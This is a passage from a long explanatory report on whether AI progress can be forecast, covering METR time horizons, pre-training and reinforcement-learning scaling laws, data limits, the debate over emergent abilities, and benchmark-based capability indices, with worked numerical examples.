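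The gap between tests and jobs is a bigger problem for forecasts of human-level coding. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

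Naam measures this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At OpenAI, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, they succeeded at that rate on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

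Part of this gap comes from the way Naam compares them. The benchmark figures are converted from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. The two sides also base task length on different people's completion times. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would explain most of a 33-fold gap. For an automated coder, though, the expert's time is the relevant one, because the system would have to replace people who know the company's code.

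If real work lags behind the benchmark by a constant factor, the forecast only needs a later date. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Starting from OpenAI's 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in November 2029 instead of February 2028. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the date would be March 2032. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, and researchers may give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate. But an automated coder or researcher would have to do this internal work, so results on it deserve more weight as the record gets longer.

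METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, so a date forecast for software does not apply to other kinds of work.

METR has since tried to test less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update it published in November 2026, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker where a task called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none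 of the tests useful. Designing good tests is part of AI research, and a forecaster cannot calculate a doubling time for it when the models have not yet succeeded at all.

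## Does model performance improve predictably with compute and data?

METR's trend shows that models have improved quickly but doesn't explain why, and a forecaster who knows the cause can better judge whether the trend will last. Developers usually attribute the improvement to scale. They have built larger models and trained them on more text with more compute. One measure of performance, called loss, has closely followed simple equations as scale has increased.

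### How loss depends on size and data

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model reads a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numerical settings that training adjusts.

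In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the researchers, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time. They found that loss followed a power law in parameters, tokens and compute, so multiplying any of these by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5% when data and compute were plentiful. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it eventually had to.

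Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) then concluded, from more than 400 models trained at DeepMind, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used the same training schedule for runs of every length, and partly because most of their models were very small. Their curves fitted the data well over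 many orders of magnitude but were a poor guide to how the next model should be built.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the extra loss from limited training data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

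Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The second term is then 0.083 and the third 0.163, so the loss is 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer has ten times that compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of √10, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

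The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the equation again. They estimated E at 1.82 and got quite different values for B and β. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants had made the fit worse. The new constants are more consistent with the practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, but they reduce the predicted drop in loss from using ten times Chinchilla's compute from 0.072 to 0.053.

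| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| A hundred times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters, same text | No limit | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 1.89 |

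### Forecasting the loss of a model before training it

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast of a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. In OpenAI's published chart, GPT-4's actual loss is almost exactly on the curve.

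OpenAI disclosed the forecast together with the result, so outsiders have to trust that the forecast came first, and a company has less reason to publicise a forecast that failed. But the method has also worked well for models of particle physics. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted an equation to small runs, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute. Each model's loss was within 1% of the forecast.

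An error of 1% in predicted loss matters because ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by less than 4%. *Skaling* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' equation missed the losses of much larger runs by about 2.5% when fitted to a full grid of smaller runs, and by about 10% when the grid was sparse. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (2026) that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for forecasts at more compute than the fit covers. Accurate forecasts of loss therefore depend on careful experiments, and probably come from companies that can afford many trial runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, recommends treating a scaling law as "a local empirical model rather than as a universal theorem".

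Developers could forecast loss perfectly and still not know which skills the lower loss will bring. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a fall of 0.07 could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from much better guesses at a few difficult steps in proofs and programs. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%, but both models ranked below 95% of people on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on some short programming problems, but wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

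### Does reinforcement learning scale in the same way?

Models first learn to predict text, a stage called pre-training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ways of answering more likely. Much of the recent progress in mathematics, programming and work as an agent comes from RL. At first, RL used little compute compared with pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for RL on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training, but a chart from xAI suggests that by July 2025 the two stages of its Grok 4 model used about the same amount.

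The most thorough public test of whether RL scales predictably comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one AI chip. Most runs trained a model of eight billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of the 1,000 problems 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate, R, which they described with an S-shaped curve:

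R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Khatri and colleagues found that k was about 2 for their best recipe, ScaleRL. With k at 2, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times the compute, and further training then adds almost nothing.

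The main test fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and extended it to 100,000. The run followed the curve closely. A larger model's run also closely followed its curve, which was fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000. These are real forecasts, but they reach only two or three times as far as the data, and each covers the later part of a run already under way. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss spanned a factor of 10,000 in compute and was for a model that did not yet exist.

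The same method can also have different ceilings. In one comparison, storing some numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models and longer chains of reasoning raised it too. Some recipes that did better at first had lower ceilings. A plateau may therefore mean only that a developer needs a better recipe or a bigger model. The forecasts also applied to problems of the same kind as those in training, mostly mathematics, and Khatri and colleagues left training agents to future work.

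Recent results suggest that performance can be forecast from compute, though less reliably in coding than in mathematics. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted an equation to two small models and used it to forecast a larger model's success rate on mathematics and code, with four times the largest compute in the fit. The forecast was 51.7% and the measured rate was 51.3%, but the model reached only 42.9% when the same compute was divided in a naive way. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), forecasts at twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, where training is noisier. An S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. The two forecasts eventually diverge because only the S-curve has a ceiling, and the data can't yet show which is right.

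Meta claims "smooth, predictable gains" from large-scale RL on its Muse Spark model, released in 2026. The straight line in its chart shows gains on the training data, which is a weaker test than the separate problems Khatri and colleagues used.

Predictable gains can still require too much compute to be worth pursuing. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used a chart that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more RL compute raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. A hundred times more inference compute, which lets a finished model reason for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The second gain is about twice as large, so RL compute must increase 10,000 times to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times the inference compute is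 worth about 100 times the pre-training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord concluded from this that a step of the same size through RL alone would take about a million times the RL compute.

Companies could afford such poor returns while RL was a tiny share of training costs. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, using ten times as much of it raises the total by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, using ten times as much RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point, and that the next tenfold increase in RL might be the last inexpensive one.

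Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but gives little weight to the factor of 10,000. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and Besiroglu and his co-authors did their re-fit there. The paper points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, that there were few data points, and that better methods can steepen the line, as in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, where ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as an older method. It also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so lengthy reasoning does not stay expensive.

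Ord's figure is very sensitive to the slope. If better methods doubled the slope, his factor of a million would become a thousand. That is still an enormous increase for a company that already uses half its training compute for RL, so his point about the small starting base holds even if his number is wrong. But METR's time horizons kept growing quickly after he wrote, so it would have been a mistake to infer from his argument that progress was about to stop. Outsiders don't know how much of that growth came from RL, larger pre-training runs or longer reasoning.

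### Will developers run out of text?

By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on an estimated 26.5 trillion tokens of text, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this growing demand with the stock of public text written by people. They expected training sets to become as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests so that it is cheaper to run.

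The last row of the table above shows the effect if text were limited in this way. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, hardly better than the 1.86 that a developer gets with ten times Chinchilla's compute and three times its text. With the re-fitted constants, limited text matters less because the third term is smaller. In either case, adding parameters reduces the loss by less and less once the amount of text stops growing.

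The equation assumes fresh text, but developers can also show a model the same text several times or have another model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested both methods and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on other tests, whichever method had produced it. An equation fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters then predicted the losses of models with up to 600 million parameters, with a typical error of about 8%. That error is twice the gain from a tenfold increase in Chinchilla's compute, though the researchers call the transfer clean. Because they tested no larger models, the results are a weak guide to what the leading companies can do. Developers can also train several models on the same data and combine their predictions, using extra compute for each model to make up for the lack of text. *Improving Data-Constrained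 Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) gives a scaling law for this method.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs problems more than text. Khatri and colleagues' model trained repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so mathematics problems, learning from its own attempts. But RL also requires a way to grade the attempts, ideally by computer, which is easy for a program that must pass tests and hard for a research proposal. A shortage of text may therefore delay human-level coding less than it delays AI that outperforms experts in most fields.

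By December 2026 the period that Villalobos and colleagues named had begun, but outsiders can't say whether any developer has reached the limit. Companies keep such details secret. In 2023, for example, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4's dataset. Training methods are also improving. Meta says that Muse Spark reached the same capabilities as the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. This shows that forecasters can't treat the constants of 2022 as permanent, though a saving in compute isn't necessarily a saving in text.

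### Amodei's argument from scaling laws

Amodei made his June 2026 forecast of powerful AI conditional on scaling laws holding for another year or two. He described these laws as predicting "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power", and linked to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. That paper measured loss, not general cognitive capability. Its central result is a power law, in which equal improvements need ever larger increases in compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the law, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.072, and the second lowers it by 0.051.

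Amodei could fairly reply that small changes in loss have come with large changes in ability. Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. For Chinchilla, an increase of that size lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which looks trivial compared with the difference in ability between successive GPT models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also provides direct evidence that lower loss helps later in training. Models with a lower loss after pre-training consistently performed better after a given amount of RL, and the relationship became more regular as the amount of RL grew. So if developers keep scaling up, we can safely expect better models.

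A forecast of powerful AI by mid-2028 also requires two other numbers. The first is the growth of compute over those two years, which depends on chips, power and money. Scaling laws don't provide it because they relate loss to compute and contain no dates. The second is the loss at which a model becomes powerful AI, which Amodei does not give. Without that figure, the laws could hold perfectly until 2028 and the best model could still be well past the milestone or far short of it. Forecasters who use time horizons have the same difficulty, but it is worse here because a loss of 1.8 does not resemble anything a person does, whereas a task that takes a person a month at least resembles a job.

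Perhaps Amodei was using "scaling laws" loosely, to mean the whole record of models improving as companies spend more on them. METR's time horizons would then support him better than Kaplan's curves do. If the trend in time horizons is extended to 2028, it comfortably covers the days or weeks of independent work in his definition of powerful AI. But the definition also requires expertise in most fields, and METR's main series is based largely on software tasks.

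A developer could provide better evidence by forecasting a model's capabilities before training it. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register such forecasts before large training runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. If Anthropic published forecasts for the skills in Amodei's definition, and its next models performed as forecast, readers would have a reason to believe that more compute will lead to powerful AI, which loss curves can't provide.

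## Can the arrival of a particular skill be predicted from scale?

Milestone forecasts predict skills rather than loss, so a forecaster who relies on scale has to know how large a model must be to do the work in question. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether anyone can know this in advance.

The dispute began when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of skills that seemed to appear abruptly. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump only at 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in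 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

A flat score as models grow is poor evidence either that a method has reached its limit or that more compute will help. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design and about eight times the compute, and it scored well above chance. But Wei and colleagues also knew of dozens of tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance.

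### Are the jumps an effect of scoring?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets credit only if every step is right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. It succeeds 11% of the time at 80% accuracy per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. A gradual gain of 15 percentage points in accuracy per step therefore multiplies the success rate by more than five. At 50% accuracy per step, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

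The same reasoning connects jumps in scores to smooth scaling laws. By the definition of loss, a model gives the right token a probability of e^(−loss). If an answer is n tokens long and every token has to be right,

probability of a correct answer ≈ e^(−n × loss)

As models are scaled up, their loss can fall along a smooth power law while their share of correct answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The climb looks steeper when the answers are longer.

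Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation by asking GPT-3 models to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When the researchers instead counted how many edits would turn each answer into the right one, the same answers showed steady improvement with size. They then added more test questions, and even the smallest model scored above chance under the original rule.

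They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors, where other researchers had already labelled the emergent abilities. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's top-ranked option in a multiple-choice question is correct. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. Image models that improved smoothly at recognising handwritten characters seemed to gain the skill abruptly when they got credit only for classifying a whole series correctly. Chance may explain some of the other jumps, since researchers can search tens of thousands of combinations of task, scoring rule and model family in BIG-Bench.

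The paper explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities, and claims only that some reported cases were mirages. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they added that this did not help predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

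### Why smooth curves do not settle the dispute

Partial credit is useful for studying models, but most of the milestones in developers' forecasts require the whole task to be done correctly. A program may not run if one line is wrong, and a single false step invalidates a proof. If an AI system gets 95% of the steps right, an employer still needs someone to find the wrong ones.

Long jobs make this worse, as the same calculation shows for tasks of 10 and 100 steps:

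| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A forecaster who correctly expected steady improvement on each step could still be badly wrong about the whole job. Suppose she predicts 99% accuracy per step for next year's model and it reaches 99.5%. She is off by only half a point per step, but the model completes 61% of the 100-step tasks instead of the 37% she expected. Mistakes do less damage in real work than in the table, because a programmer or an agent can notice them and go back. But the success rate then also depends on how often the model catches its own errors, which makes it harder to forecast.

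A skill can also improve along a smooth curve that researchers could not have predicted. Once they have tested many models on both sides of a steep rise, they can fit an S-curve to the results. Before the rise, they have only scores near zero, which are equally consistent with an S-curve that turns upwards at ten times the compute used so far and one that turns upwards at a thousand times.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell.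 The other four were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics word problems. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise.

Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The turning point remained under both measures, whereas Schaeffer and his co-authors had made jumps in LaMDA's results disappear by switching to the Brier score. The Brier score did improve a little before the threshold, but Du and colleagues doubted that such a change always reflects progress on the task.

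Amodei's argument from scaling laws lacks a threshold of this kind. But Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that crossed it, so nobody knows the threshold for a skill that no model yet has. Their figure of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokenizer.

### Forecasts of skills that smaller models already have

Forecasters do best when small models already succeed now and then. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores is the leading example. The test was HumanEval, a set of short problems that ask for a function in the Python language. OpenAI found that, for a group of problems, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in compute C:

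average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose, for example, that each tenfold increase in compute halves the quantity on the left. The success rate on a problem that a model solves in 1% of its attempts would then rise to 10%, 32% and 56% after one, two and three tenfold increases. Someone who had measured the 1% accurately could have predicted the rise to 56%, even though it looks like the appearance of a new skill.

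OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fitted the law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show, and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

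OpenAI could use the law only for problems that the smaller models had solved at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The method therefore gave no forecast for problems that none of the smaller models could solve, which are the ones that would show a new skill.

The same report includes a task on which extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, which is why the organisers of a prize for such tasks had selected it, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

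Outsiders cannot train a series of models like OpenAI's, but they can compare released models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They reduced these scores to three underlying measures that accounted for about 97% of the differences between models. They used 47 models, trained with no more compute than Meta's Llama 2 7B, to fit S-curves linking the measures to performance on harder tasks, and tested the curves on 30 larger models.

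The curves worked well, even on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by fitting the curves to still weaker models. They also used the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to forecast how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. In May 2024 they registered their equations publicly, and four months later checked them against 20 newly released models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up under stricter testing than most researchers in this field have done.

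Ruan and colleagues predicted a strong model's performance on one task from the same model's scores on other tasks. The model had to exist already, so this method alone can't predict when a skill will arrive. When they used training compute as the predictor instead, the forecasts were much worse, because some families of models get far more ability out of the same compute than others. Within one family, the main measure of ability did rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. A developer could therefore use compute to forecast that measure for its own future models, then use the measure to forecast their performance on a task, as long as it kept to the same training recipe.

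More flexible methods reduce the errors further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of publicly released models to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-curve. The researchers chose a neural network because no single equation fits every task. Some scores rise steadily with scale, some level off and some fall. The average could still include large errors on the few tasks where a score suddenly jumps, and the method can't make a prediction without earlier scores.

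### Forecasts made before a skill appears

Predicting a skill is harder when every available model still performs no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A finetuned model begins to succeed at a smaller scale than an ordinary one, and more examples reduce that scale further. They finetuned a weak model on different numbers of examples and measured how this scale changed. They then extrapolated to the few examples that a model would normally see in its instructions, to predict when an ordinary model would begin to succeed.

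They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of public models. Using only versions of the three-billion-parameter model that performed at or near chance, they predicted when the series would begin to succeed at four tasks, then checked the predictions against models with seven and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which the skill appeared. When they used only weaker and weaker versions, they could still predict success on MMLU with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had used. The factor was 3.9 for mathematics word problems and about two for the other two tasks, which test grammar and common sense.

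If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, predicting a skill a factor of four ahead in compute gives about a year's notice, and a factor of two gives about six months. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far less than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which concerned a skill that small models already had. The tolerance of 0.1 in the loss would also be too wide for today's models. By Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only 0.07, so a prediction within that tolerance could be wrong by more than a factor of ten in compute.

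Snell and colleagues made one forecast about a skill that the models in question had not yet shown. The three Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The researchers predicted that models in the series would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

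*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the extra training with hints, giving models varying amounts of help with each problem. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored close to zero unaided, and extra help had much the same effect as a larger model. The paper fits one equation to model size and amount of help, then sets the help to zero to predict how a larger model would do unaided. An equation fitted only to the unaided scores gave predictions that were too high. The approach is promising for exam questions, but somebody has to write the hints, which is hard to do for a research project whose answer nobody knows.

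### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from scale, even though the model only has to assign a probability to each option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) took five families of models and 12 benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely a model's result followed its training compute. On a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they measured the probability relative to only the options offered, and it fell further when they converted the probabilities into right and wrong answers.

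Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. The model picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%, so it picks the wrong one even though the right answer's probability has doubled. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale. The Brier score did not solve this problem, so continuous scoring can remove an apparent jump and still leave the result hard to predict.

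Simple forecasts did not work for most of the tasks re-examined in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). The paper covered 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported regular scaling. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

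The result for a given task could also vary. In one research group's data, scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as loss improved, while another group's models showed a clean trend on the same test. The two groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer options, among other differences. Even switching the text used to measure loss could change which of two training sets appeared better.

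Skills outside the 39% may still be predictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues tested one family of equations on other people's experiments, and they expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Developers also have an advantage, because they can keep the model's design, the training text and the test fixed as they enlarge the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under such controlled conditions. The advantage lasts only while the training method stays the same, and the companies that forecast human-level coding expect to keep changing it.

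### Why averages are smoother than single skills

Averaging over many tasks partly cancels out the irregularities in single tasks. One skill may improve suddenly this year and another next year, while the average rises steadily. The same effect smooths METR's time horizons, because the tasks behind them vary so much in length and difficulty that a better model usually passes a few more.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts this general improvement, which researchers expect from scale, with particular capabilities that surprise even a model's designers. In Ruan and colleagues' data, one general measure, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models. The next two measures, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, accounted for most of the rest.

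The best-known average is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. The method comes from the design of school examinations. Every model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all need to take the same tests, because benchmarks that some models share make it possible to compare the others. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

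In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about eight points a year. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held.

The index clearly shows steady progress, but its trend has a mixed record as a forecast. Extending the old trend from April 2024 would have given a forecast for September 2026 that was about 17 points too low, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trend also measures progress over time rather than against compute, so it combines the effects of larger training runs with those of better methods, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It would change if any of these sped up or ran out.

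Even a perfect forecast of the index would not reveal which skill comes next. A model can gain ten points mainly through mathematics or mainly through programming, so two models with the same score can be good at different things. The difficulty of a new benchmark, D, also can't be pinned down while every model scores close to zero, because many values far above C fit Epoch AI's equation. The milestones in developers' forecasts are of unknown difficulty too. Nobody has placed "automated AI researcher" on the scale, so the trend can't be used to predict the year in which models will reach it.

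### One model, two scores

The recent ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly a score can rise from near zero, and how much it can depend on something other than the model. It is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%.

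Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness on the same day, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it can still see of its earlier steps. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of previous moves.

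The model was the same in both tests, so training compute can't explain the 37-point gap. A scaling law that predicted the score perfectly for one harness would have been far off for the other. Other inputs also matter in small models. Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their training text, and the second series reached the turning point on MMLU earlier.

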